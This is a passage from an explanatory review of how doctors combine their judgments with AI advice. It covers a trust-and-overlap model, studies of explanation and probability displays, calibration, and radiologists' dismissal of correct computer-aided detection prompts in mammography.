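where *H* is the doctor's capability, *A* the AI's, *t* the trust weight, *o* the overlap, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the ratio into a probability. The top of the fraction is the evidence pointing the right way, and the bottom is the noise. The overlap appears only in the noise, because a misleading cue does more damage when the doctor counts it twice. The doctor alone is right with probability Φ(√(*H*/2)), and the AI alone with probability Φ(√(*A*/2)).

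Comparing these probabilities gives three regions. In the region Kong and colleagues call complementarity, the team is most accurate. In impairment, the doctor alone is most accurate, and in automation, the AI alone is. A doctor who weighted all the evidence correctly would never do worse with the AI than either would alone, so in this model impairment and automation result from how the doctor combines the evidence.

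### Can a more capable AI make the team worse?

In the model, a better AI can lower the team's accuracy. Suppose a doctor has 100 cues and is right 80 percent of the time. The doctor already has 90 percent of the AI's cues but ignores this overlap. The table gives the formula's results for this case.

| Cues the AI has | New to the doctor | AI alone | Team, trust weight 1 | Team, trust weight 0.25 |
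|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 60.5% | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| 30 | 3 | 67.8% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| 80 | 8 | 77.4% | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| 100 | 10 | 80.0% | 80.6% | 80.4% |
| 110 | 11 | 81.1% | 80.9% | 80.5% |

An AI with 30 cues is more accurate than one with 10, but the accuracy of a doctor who fully trusts the AI drops from 79.3 to 79.0 percent. Of the 20 additional cues, two are new to the doctor and the other 18 are counted twice. Beyond about 30 cues, the new information starts to outweigh the double counting, and at 80 cues the doctor's accuracy is back to 80 percent.

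The claim is correct, but the loss is small. Even if the AI had no new cues, this doctor would lose at most 1.4 percentage points at a trust weight of 1. The low-trust column shows why Kong and colleagues don't treat undertrust as simply a mistake. A doctor who gives a weak and redundant AI a quarter of full weight avoids nearly all the harm.

According to the formula, ignoring the overlap can push doctors below their unassisted accuracy only if the AI is less capable than they are, whatever the trust weight. Double counting alone therefore doesn't explain how an AI that outscores doctors could make them worse on average. The model also assumes that the AI's probabilities are accurate, but the chest X-ray AI's may have been too high.

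### How good can the AI be before the team trails it?

For an AI that outscores doctors, the boundary that matters is between complementarity and automation. The next table shows how accurate the AI can be before it does better alone than with the same doctor, who is right 80 percent of the time. It ignores the overlap. Kong and colleagues estimated the lower weight, 0.285, from real participants.

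| Share of the AI's cues that the doctor already has | Trust weight 1 | Trust weight 0.285 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No limit | 90.0% |
| 30% | 90.2% | 84.6% |
| 60% | 84.2% | 82.1% |
| 90% | 80.8% | 80.4% |

If the doctor and the AI mostly read the same evidence, they help each other only within a tiny range of AI accuracy. At 90 percent overlap, an AI that is right 82 percent of the time would already do better alone than with this doctor, whatever weight the doctor gave its advice. With less overlap, trust matters much more. At 30 percent overlap, the doctor could still improve on an AI with 88 percent accuracy by giving its advice full weight, but not by giving it a weight of 0.285.

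More overlap always shrinks this range, so an AI that supplies what doctors tend to miss could help them more than an equally accurate AI that supplies what they already notice. Kong and colleagues recommend training AIs to do the former. This is reasonable, but it assumes that developers can measure the overlap, which depends on the doctor as well as the AI.

### A test on multiple-choice questions

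Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from ChatBench, an online experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered a question, saw the response of GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people.

Accuracy rose from 61.2 percent without AI to 82.4 percent with it. With GPT-4o, the AI alone scored 88.4 percent and the team 85.1 percent, which puts this result in the automation region. With Llama, the team scored 79.5 percent and the AI alone 78.7 percent, a difference too small to tell which did better.

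The estimated trust weight was 0.285, similar to the weight radiologists gave the chest X-ray AI. Overlap was only about 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama, so participants had little to double count. Most of their loss with GPT-4o came from giving it too little weight.

Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule for cases where the person and the AI disagreed. The rule picked the answer more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on the question. It picked GPT-4o's answer in about 92 percent of disagreements, while the real participants did so in 70 percent. The rule would have raised the team's accuracy from 85.1 to 87.7 percent, closing most of the gap with GPT-4o alone but leaving the team slightly less accurate.

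For Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the participants. The participants could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule had only two numbers. This is some evidence that people can recognize a weaker AI's mistakes when they see its reasoning, an ability that a weight on advice doesn't capture.

The participants were online workers answering exam questions, not clinicians. Kong and colleagues warn that their estimates may not transfer to medicine, where wrongly recommending automation could do harm.

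### RareLens, where doctors recovered about half the gap

In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an AI on rare diseases, where it should know a good deal that doctors don't. There are more than 7,000 rare diseases, and a doctor will never see most of them. The RareLens system gives the same case to several LLMs, then combines their answers using another model trained on past cases.

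In the study, 23 physicians from 10 hospitals worked through 1,287 past cases, 371 of them involving rare diseases. Different physicians handled the same case with and without access to RareLens. Those with access first formed an impression, then could view the AI's output before submitting a decision.

The first step was to flag patients who might have a rare disease. Unassisted physicians caught 36.9 percent of the rare cases, assisted physicians caught 56.9 percent, and RareLens alone caught 78.4 percent. Assistance closed about half the gap between unassisted physicians and the AI, and it barely changed how often physicians correctly cleared patients without a rare disease.

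The gap between assisted physicians and the AI grew in later steps. A rare case counted as a full success only if it was flagged, the right diagnosis was among the first five candidates and then ranked first after test results, an appropriate treatment was among the first five, and at least one of three forecasts was correct. RareLens managed this in 21.3 percent of the rare cases, assisted physicians in 10.0 percent and unassisted physicians in 0.8 percent. A case that failed one step couldn't continue, so small shortfalls accumulated. The assisted physicians' success rate was 73 percent of the AI's after the first step, 62 percent after the second and 47 percent at the end.

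These results look like they fall in the automation region, with a low trust weight. In theory, a doctor who shares few cues with the AI could add something to even a very accurate AI, but only by giving its evidence a lot of weight. Chen and colleagues didn't measure trust or overlap, so this is an interpretation. They mention algorithm aversion and attachment to a first impression as possible reasons for the gap. Some physicians may also have chosen not to look at the output.

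Chen and colleagues also report that assistance turned 49.8 percent of wrong screening answers into right ones and only 7.3 percent of right answers into wrong ones. Different physicians gave the assisted and unassisted answers, so these figures don't show anyone changing their mind. Even without assistance, a second physician would have gotten right some of the answers the first got wrong.

### Teams that did beat the AI

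In medicine, the evidence that doctors and AI do better together than either does alone is stronger when a formula combines their judgments than when doctors do. Agarwal and colleagues' formula for combining radiologists' probabilities with the AI's did slightly better than the AI alone, so the radiologists had useful information to add. But the radiologists themselves did no better on average when they saw the AI's predictions. Berger and colleagues write that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments works well in general.

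On the bird photographs, people working with the AI beat the AI alone, and by more than the model predicts. With no overlap and ideal weights, a person who is right 81 percent of the time and an AI that is right 73 percent of the time should reach about 86 percent together, but the participants reached 90. For the hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 55 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 73.4 percent, barely above the AI's 73. These people had almost nothing to add, so better use of the AI's advice could at best have brought them about level with it.

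The 90 percent may be partly luck, or a result of fitting a simple yes-or-no model to a different task. The AI's mistakes on birds may also have been easy to spot. Cabrera and colleagues told some participants how accurate the AI was on particular types of image, which would let them overrule it where it was weak and follow it elsewhere. The model can't represent this, because it includes the AI's overall capability and overlap but not the kinds of case it gets wrong. Two diagnostic AIs with the same AUC could therefore help a doctor by very different amounts, depending on whether their errors fall in a type of patient the doctor can recognize.

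## Do probabilities, confidence levels and explanations change the weight doctors give to AI?

An AI can present the same answer to a doctor as a label alone, a probability, a ranked list, a box drawn on an image or a written explanation. Experiments show that the display can change how often doctors follow the advice, but there is much less evidence that any display helps them tell right advice from wrong.

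A display can make an AI's advice more persuasive without making doctors better at judging it. Suppose a new display makes the invented doctor from the first section, who scored 816 out of 1,000 with the AI's help, 10 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's advice in disputed cases, whether the advice is right or wrong. The score rises to 832 because the AI is right in most of those cases, but the doctor is no better at telling good advice from bad. If the doctor had been right in most of them instead, the same display would have lowered the score. To show better judgment, a study has to find that acceptance of right advice rises more than acceptance of wrong advice.

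### One neural network, several displays

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues tested 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. Participants chose among seven diagnoses for photographs of pigmented skin lesions. They answered once unaided, then saw one of four kinds of support and answered again. Three kinds came from the same neural network, and the fourth showed how often 511 earlier human raters had picked each diagnosis.

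| Display | Average time to answer | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | 4.6 seconds | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| Network's probability that the lesion is malignant | 5.2 seconds | No improvement |
| Similar past images with known diagnoses | 16.5 seconds | No improvement |
| Earlier human raters' choices among the seven diagnoses | 4.5 seconds | Improved |

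The task was to name the disease, and a doctor can't tell from an 84 percent chance of malignancy whether a lesion is a melanoma or a basal cell carcinoma. So the malignancy probability's failure to help doesn't show that doctors discount advice given as a single number. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that the number might still help with a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy.

For the similar images, the network retrieved the four closest matches for each diagnosis, and participants had to draw their own conclusions. They looked at fewer of these images as the test went on. A similar tool did much better in *AI co-pilot*, where searching for similar patients raised radiology residents' accuracy on CT scans of rare lung diseases from 17 to 34 percent. The search may have helped by bringing up diseases the residents would not have thought of, whereas the skin experiment listed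 every possible diagnosis on the screen. Neither result separates the effect of helpful matches from that of misleading ones.

Participants could see from the seven probabilities how far ahead the top diagnosis was, which a label alone doesn't show. They switched more often when the network's probability for its first choice was far above its probability for theirs. When they kept an answer that the network disagreed with, it was usually one the network ranked second or third. They also changed 37.5 percent of the answers they were unsure about, but only 14.7 percent of those they were confident in, with confidence measured by answering speed.

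In a second experiment, Tschandl and colleagues altered some of the probabilities so that they favoured a random wrong diagnosis. The 155 participants gained a median of 9.5 points with the genuine probabilities and lost a median of 6.3 points with the altered ones. Experts were misled too. The experiment used only the seven-probability display, so it doesn't show whether people follow wrong advice more often in this format than in another.

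Even with the best display, individual raters only matched the network's accuracy. They saw equal numbers of each diagnosis, so they should be compared with the network's average accuracy across the seven diagnoses, which was 77.7 percent on the full test collection. The paper also reports that people and AI together were more accurate than either alone, but this result came from combining their answers statistically. The pooled answers of many raters were 73.7 percent correct, the network's were 76.9 percent correct, and the two combined were 81.0 percent correct.

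### A box on the X-ray or a typical example beside it

In 2022, 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists, read the eight chest X-ray cases that Gaube and colleagues had used. Each physician opened the image, then saw written advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right in six randomly chosen cases and wrong in two. Some physicians saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the image that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others saw a global explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's. Radiologists on the research team had prepared both types, and the suggested diagnoses were the same with either one.

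When the advice was right, physicians made the correct diagnosis in 92.8 percent of cases with boxes and 85.3 percent with typical examples. When it was wrong, they were correct in 23.6 percent of cases with boxes and 26.1 percent with examples. The difference between boxes and examples was statistically significant only when the advice was right, but there were far fewer decisions with wrong advice (429, against 1,306 with right advice). Boxes helped physicians use correct advice more than examples did, and may also have made wrong advice slightly more damaging.

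Individual cases suggest how both could happen. When the AI correctly reported a rib fracture, 64 percent of the physicians who saw a box diagnosed it, against 46 percent of those who saw an example. A fracture is easy to overlook but easy to confirm once someone points to it. When the AI wrongly reported pneumonia on a normal X-ray, 6 of the 28 physicians who saw a box got the right answer, against 11 of the 28 who saw an example. These groups are small, and some other cases showed the opposite pattern.

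Physicians also spent about four seconds less on the advice when it came with a box. The researchers combined speed with agreement into a measure they called simple trust, which is high when people quickly accept the AI's diagnosis. Boxes raised simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpreted this as physicians relying on the advice without verifying it, and warned that boxes could reduce underreliance while increasing overreliance. But a faster decision doesn't necessarily mean that physicians skipped verification, because a box also makes checking faster by shortening the search for the finding.

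This experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether boxes are better than a diagnosis alone. Gaube and colleagues' second experiment compared advice with and without arrows on the image, and the arrows helped the doctors who weren't radiologists. But all the advice was correct, so these doctors could have gained just as much by following any advice more readily.

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about explanations of an AI that judges how far a cancer has spread (its stage). One type of explanation let them check individual lesions, but not how the AI had got from the lesions to a stage. Their confidence in the AI rose when the explanation matched what they saw and fell when it exposed an error. Highlighting a region is probably most useful when the doctor can answer the question by looking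 at that region.

### Adding reasons to a skin-cancer diagnosis

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) gives the cleanest comparison between AI diagnoses with and without reasons. 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, judged whether lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. Each clinician saw the same 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart, without knowing that the images would return. They had no AI the first time, the AI's diagnosis the second time, and the same diagnosis with an explanation the third time. The explanations named features that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion, and outlined where the AI had found them.

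| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI, all images | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, was 81 percent. Clinicians improved with its help but remained well below it. Adding reasons to the diagnosis didn't significantly improve their accuracy further.

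Clinicians agreed with the AI slightly more often when it gave reasons. If the AI was right on about 81 percent of the images, the table implies that agreement with correct diagnoses rose by about two points, from 80 to 82 percent. Agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by nearly five points, but this increase is uncertain (its interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9 points), so the study doesn't establish that the reasons did harm. It also gives no sign that they helped clinicians catch the AI's mistakes, which is the usual argument for providing them. The reasons always came in the third session, so some of the change could be due to seeing the images again.

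Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12 percent, and their trust in the AI's diagnoses rose by about 18 percent. When a clinician and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, the clinician trusted the AI more if its reasons overlapped with those the clinician had given in the first session. Doctors may find an explanation most convincing when it repeats what they already think, even though they need it least then.

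A follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a significant benefit from explanations, of 2.8 points in balanced accuracy over the plain AI. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports a larger one. Radiologists looking for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays averaged 83.8 percent balanced accuracy with an explainable AI and 79.1 percent with an AI that gave no explanation. Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4 percent, so the gain seems to have come from clearing more healthy patients. The radiologists may have learned to reject the AI's false alarms or may have accepted more of its correct all-clears, and accuracy alone can't show which. We would also expect a gain of a few points if explanations simply made people follow an AI that is usually right.

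### Written reasoning from a chatbot

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared written formats for AI advice. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: an answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a diagnosis.

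| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over control (95% interval) | Agreement with GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first diagnosis | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong.

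Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The last column doesn't support that very well, because radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw little more than the answer. Some of the benefit must have come from elsewhere, possibly from GPT-4 giving more correct answers when asked to reason step by step. The researchers had therefore changed the advice as well as its presentation.

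Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of reading GPT-4's reasoning from the effect of getting more accurate advice. The reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, but they point out that this also removes the cases where AI support made the most difference. These results probably mean that reasoning from a better-prompted model helps radiologists, but that the contribution of reading the reasons is still unknown.

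The ranked list resembles the way doctors usually consider several diagnoses, but when its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists' final answers matched it in most cases. Some of them would have made the same mistake unaided, perhaps because GPT-4's errors in that format fell on different and harder cases. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a list of alternatives will make doctors more sceptical of the one at the top.

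### Doses with no known right answer

Experiments on diagnosis can score a doctor's answer, but treatment often has no agreed right answer, and an explanation might matter more there. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive-care doctors cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctors chose a rate of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

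Every doctor worked under four conditions with different patients. They saw the patient's data alone, with the spread of doses other doctors had given similar patients, with an AI's suggested doses, or with those suggested doses and an explanation. The explanation listed the five patient characteristics that counted most in assigning the patient to one of the AI's 750 categories.

| Added information | Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (mcg per kg per minute) |
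|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

These are differences, in either direction, from what doctors prescribed for the same patients with no added information. The shifts were statistically significant when doctors saw the AI's dose, with or without an explanation, but not when they saw other doctors' doses. The explanation did not increase the shift. In a separate simulation, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians who had already chosen a dose changed it in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's, so a dose shown alone can be quite influential.

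Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the AI's dose may already have had as much influence as it could, or that the explanation was too basic to persuade anyone. Several doctors also commented that the listed characteristics made little physiological sense. A simpler problem may be that the list explained why the AI had put the patient in a category but not why the dose was right for that category, which a doctor deciding on a dose would want to know.

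The doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them higher did not follow the explained advice more closely. Because nobody knew the best dose, the experiment can't separate acceptance of good advice from acceptance of bad advice. It shows only that adding this explanation did not detectably increase the advice's influence on the doctors.

### Confidence rises more easily than accuracy

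Explanations often change how people feel about a decision without improving the decision. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics became more confident with an AI designed to be interpretable, but not significantly more accurate. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations increased perceived trust in four of seven medical imaging studies, but higher perceived trust isn't evidence that clinicians used the AI better.

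*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a non-medical experiment in which participants answered a question, then saw the AI's answer, and then its explanation. They were 49.8 percent accurate after seeing the answer and 48.8 percent after the explanation, but only the explanation raised their confidence. They had been told that the AI was historically about 76 percent accurate. Those who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt a conflicting one from the AI.

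Statements of the AI's confidence have had only small effects on people's confidence and trust so far. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), another general experiment, found that people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The type of explanation made no difference. In the skin-cancer study by Chanda and colleagues, the explained diagnoses came with the words "strong evidence" or "some evidence". Clinicians' trust averaged 6.95 out of 10 when the AI was confident and 6.96 when it was uncertain.

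The 2022 chest X-ray experiment showed a confidence between 65 and 94 percent with every diagnosis. The number had no significant effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their answers. Ignoring it was reasonable, because the researchers had drawn it at random, regardless of whether the advice was right. When the advice was correct, explaining it with boxes helped radiologists more than explaining it with examples only if the stated confidence was low. For the other doctors, boxes helped more than examples only if the stated confidence was high. The researchers had also made the explanations more precise at high confidence, so these results can't be attributed to the number alone.

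*Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore complicated uncertainty information and treat an AI's output as simply correct or incorrect. That may be true, but doctors also need a reason to think the displayed confidence is informative.

### What an 80 percent probability is worth

A probability is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens. If a calibrated AI gives each patient in a group an 80 percent chance of disease, 80 in every 100 of them turn out to have it. Calibration is separate from the ability to rank patients by risk, which the AUC measures. It also depends on which patients the AI is used on.

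Suppose developers calibrate an AI in a hospital where half the patients have a disease. The odds of disease start out even, and a prediction of 80 percent raises them to 4 to 1, so the prediction has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the AI reads images equally well at clinics where the disease is more or less common, the same prediction still has a likelihood ratio of 4, but the starting odds are different.

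| Patients with the disease | Probability on the screen | Patients given that probability who have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 10% | 80% | 31% |
| 2% | 80% | 8% |

The AI's AUC is the same in every row. In the last clinic, a doctor who starts at 2 percent, sees the AI's estimate of 80 percent and settles on 8 percent gives the advice a weight of only 0.08. This would look like extreme discounting, but the doctor would be right to discount the advice that much.

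Many neural networks are also overconfident. Chanda and colleagues corrected for this with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. For example, a raw score of 3 gives a probability of 95 percent, but dividing it by 2 first gives 82 percent. Patients keep the same ranking by predicted probability. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the correction may explain why their clinicians became more confident with AI, while clinicians in an earlier study that displayed uncorrected scores did not. The two studies differed in other ways, so this is only a guess.

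Correcting an AI's probabilities on one set of images may not make them accurate on another. Tschandl and colleagues tested their network on photographs that patients had taken of their own skin, including kinds of lesion and poor-quality pictures that were not in its training data. It named the right diagnosis for 53.9 percent of them, compared with 76.2 percent on the standard images. If its probabilities did not fall by as much, a doctor who took them at face value would have trusted it too much. The chest X-ray AI in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment may have had a similar problem, since its average probability was about twice the share of patients with a finding.

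Calibration isn't enough either. In the clinic where 10 percent of patients have the disease, an AI that gave every patient a probability of 10 percent would be perfectly calibrated but useless. The random numbers in the 2022 chest X-ray experiment had a similar defect. They averaged about 80 percent, fairly close to the 75 percent of advice that was right, but advice marked 90 percent was no more likely to be right than advice marked 70 percent.

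Hospitals can check calibration by collecting the cases where the AI put the chance of disease at about 80 percent and counting how many turned out positive. For a rare disease this takes a long time. With only 20 such cases, anywhere from 13 to 19 could easily turn out positive even if the AI were perfectly calibrated, so a hospital might use an AI for months before it could tell whether the true rate was 80 percent or 70 percent.

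## Why did radiologists dismiss correct computer prompts in mammography?

Long before these experiments, radiologists were using computer-aided detection (CAD). This software scans mammograms, the breast X-rays taken in cancer screening, and marks each spot that looks suspicious, but it gave radiologists neither a probability nor a reason. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998. It spread after 2002, when Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying more for mammograms read with it. By 2012, radiologists in a large US research network used it on 83 percent of screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

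A screening mammogram usually has four images, two of each breast. The radiologist reads them unaided, then switches on the software's marks, looks again at each marked spot, and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The FDA requires this order, as *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* explains. Radiologists must not drop a suspicion because the software left the spot unmarked, so the software should affect recalls only by adding to them.

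The same review cites a study from 2000 in which radiologists missed 21 percent of cancers. CAD could have cut that rate by 77 percent, but only if radiologists acted on its correct marks.

### Sixty-six cancers that radiologists had missed

In *Clinically missed cancer*, Nishikawa and colleagues (2012) tested how well radiologists use computer prompts. They collected 300 film mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal. In 234 cases the woman stayed free of cancer for at least two years. In the other 66 she had a cancer that at least one of two radiologists could see on the film in hindsight. Eight radiologists read all 300, first without the prompts and then with them, and recorded the location of each suspicious spot and their confidence that the woman should be recalled.

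Sensitivity rose from 55 to 61 percent with the prompts, and the average number of women recalled rose from 76 to 86. A combined score for finding and locating the lesions rose from 0.641 to 0.659, but the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The radiologists ignored 71 percent of the correct prompts on cancers they had overlooked.

Health Imaging's news report on the study, *AJR*, gives the averages behind that percentage. Three of the women had two malignant lesions each, so there were 69 to find.

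| What happened to the 69 malignant lesions | Average per radiologist |
|---|---|
| Found without the prompt | about 38 |
| Overlooked, marked, then accepted | 3.75 |
| Overlooked, marked, then dismissed | 9.25 |
| Overlooked and not marked | about 18 |

The first and last rows are estimates based on the 55 percent sensitivity. In the notation of the invented example, *a* was 0.29. Accepting all 13 correct prompts would have raised sensitivity to about 74 percent. Less experienced radiologists ignored fewer correct prompts and gained more from the software.

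### Two thousand false marks for every thousand women

Suppose 1,000 women come for screening and 5 of them have breast cancer. The software marks 80 percent of cancers and puts an average of two false marks on each examination. The radiologist sees 4 true marks and 2,000 false ones, so about 1 mark in 500 is on a cancer.

Most of those true marks don't help, because the radiologist has already found the cancer. If the radiologist finds 4 of the 5 cancers unaided, the software has an 80 percent chance of marking the fifth. That makes 0.8 useful marks per 1,000 women, or 1 in every 2,500 marks. Nishikawa gave Yeager a similar estimate in *In CAD We Trust?*, of about 2,000 false marks for every missed cancer the software finds. Lehman and colleagues put it at 2,000 to 4,000.

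It is hard to learn to trust a tool with this record. If the radiologist recognizes a third of the useful marks, the software will help find one extra cancer in about every 3,750 women, but it makes mistakes on almost every examination. Nishikawa and colleagues also calculated that it may take several thousand mammograms before a radiologist finds CAD useful. Nishikawa told Yeager that the software also seems to miss things, because its designers want it to skip spots that look worrying but aren't cancer. A radiologist who sees such a spot unmarked may conclude that the software would miss a cancer too.

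Following every mark would not have solved this problem. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, which used 120 mammograms, the software marked 73 of the 89 examinations without cancer, so recalling every woman with a mark would have meant recalling about four in five healthy women. Unlike the chest X-ray AI or GPT-4, this software did not outperform the doctors it assisted, even when it marked most of the cancers.

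### How much of the dismissal do the false marks explain?

The arithmetic justifies dismissing most marks, but whether it justifies dismissing 71 percent of the correct ones depends on how well radiologists can tell correct marks from incorrect ones.

*Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, an early account of Nishikawa's study in Diagnostic Imaging, reports about two false marks per case. The prompts led radiologists to recall about nine more of the 234 healthy women, so they acted on roughly one false mark in fifty, compared with 29 percent of the true marks on cancers they had overlooked. They looked again and judged most of the prompts correctly, rather than dismissing them blindly.

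Among the 1,000 women above, accepting 29 percent of the 0.8 useful marks would find 0.23 extra cancers. Recalling an extra 3.8 percent of healthy women (9 of 234) would add 38 false alarms, or about 165 for each extra cancer. In Lehman and colleagues' data, radiologists using CAD recalled 51,087 women and found 2,145 cancers, which is about 23 false alarms per cancer. That average includes obvious cancers, so it makes ordinary recalls look more productive than they are. Even so, for prompted recalls to find as many cancers per false alarm as other recalls, radiologists would have had to dismiss more marks than Nishikawa's readers did.

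But useful marks were much more common in the experiment than in a clinic. There were 13 among roughly 600 false ones, or about 1 in 47, some fifty times the share in the invented screening clinic. The radiologists still dismissed most of the useful marks. They may have brought their habits from the clinic, but the rarity of cancer can't be the whole explanation.

The account in Diagnostic Imaging suggests that the lesions' appearance played a role. Radiologists were twice as likely to reject a correct prompt when the cancer was visible in both views of the breast but the software had marked only one. These cancers are often subtle, and a mark on one view can look like another false alarm. In a separate study presented at the same meeting, the software marked 65 percent of masses on only one view. It marked 90 percent of calcifications (tiny specks of calcium that can indicate cancer) but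 only 61 percent of masses.

The useful prompts mark cancers that the radiologist either never noticed or saw and dismissed. When the radiologist has already dismissed a spot, a second look at the same image will often lead to the same judgment. The prompt adds little information, because the mark looks the same whether the software rated the spot barely suspicious or almost certainly malignant.

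### Other tests of reading with prompts

Prompts didn't significantly improve British readers' sensitivity, even on cases chosen to suit the software. In *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity of screening mammography*, Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) reported two experiments with radiologists, breast clinicians and radiographers. The second used 44 cancers that a reader had previously missed, with preference given to those that the software marked. Sensitivity among 35 readers was 81 percent with prompts and 78 percent without, a difference that just missed significance. The team blamed the lack of a clear benefit on the software's many false marks, its weakness on subtle cancers, and the fact that prompts can't help readers decide what a spot is. They also thought that readers might need longer to get used to the prompts.

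The 19 radiologists in *Comparison of standard and double reading* accepted more of the software's advice than Nishikawa's did, but it is not clear that they used it better. They found 42 percent of the cancers with the software and 32 percent without it, but they also recalled 24 percent of the women without cancer, up from 17 percent. With the same increase, a screening clinic would recall about 70 more healthy women in every 1,000.

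The absence of a mark can also influence a radiologist, despite the rule that it shouldn't. Taplin and colleagues gave 19 radiologists 341 mammograms, with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart. Without the software, the radiologists identified 63.2 percent of the cancers that appeared within a year, and with it they identified 62 percent, according to Patient Care, a medical news site. Lehman and colleagues write that radiologists in the study were significantly less likely to judge a visible lesion without calcifications abnormal if the software hadn't marked it. This effect could offset some of the benefit of CAD's marks.

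Radiologists don't seem too sceptical of the software when they estimate the odds of cancer from statistics alone. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) told 28 radiologists how common cancer was in a group of women, how often an imaginary CAD system detected it, how often the system raised false alarms, and whether it had called one woman's mammogram positive. The radiologists then estimated her chance of cancer without seeing the image.

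Suppose 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, and the system flags 95 percent of them and 25 percent of the healthy women. A woman with a positive result then has a 1.9 percent chance of cancer. Across all the combinations, the radiologists' estimates were on average 30 percentage points too high. Careless answers may explain part of this, since errors are mostly overestimates when the correct answer is near zero. The radiologists could each spare only a few minutes, and only three of the 28 specialized in mammography. Still, the result counts against the idea that radiologists dismiss correct marks because they underestimate the chance of cancer after a positive result. They probably dismiss them because of what they see, or don't see, in the image.

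### A score on request instead of a mark

Hupse and colleagues (2013) tested an interactive system that hid its marks until the reader asked about a particular spot (described in Medical Xpress' *Interactive decision support system ups breast CA detection*, 2013). If the software had found something there, the reader saw the mark and a score for how suspicious it was. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 mammograms, half of them normal, without help, with ordinary prompts, and with the interactive system.

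Accuracy rose from 0.57 without help to 0.62 with the interactive system (p = 0.009), but didn't change with ordinary prompts. The measure gave credit only for cancers that readers located correctly, and covered only the low false-alarm rates typical of screening. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (Samulski, Hupse and colleagues, 2010), an earlier test with four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists, also found better detection. Reading took about 86 seconds per case with the system and 85 without it.

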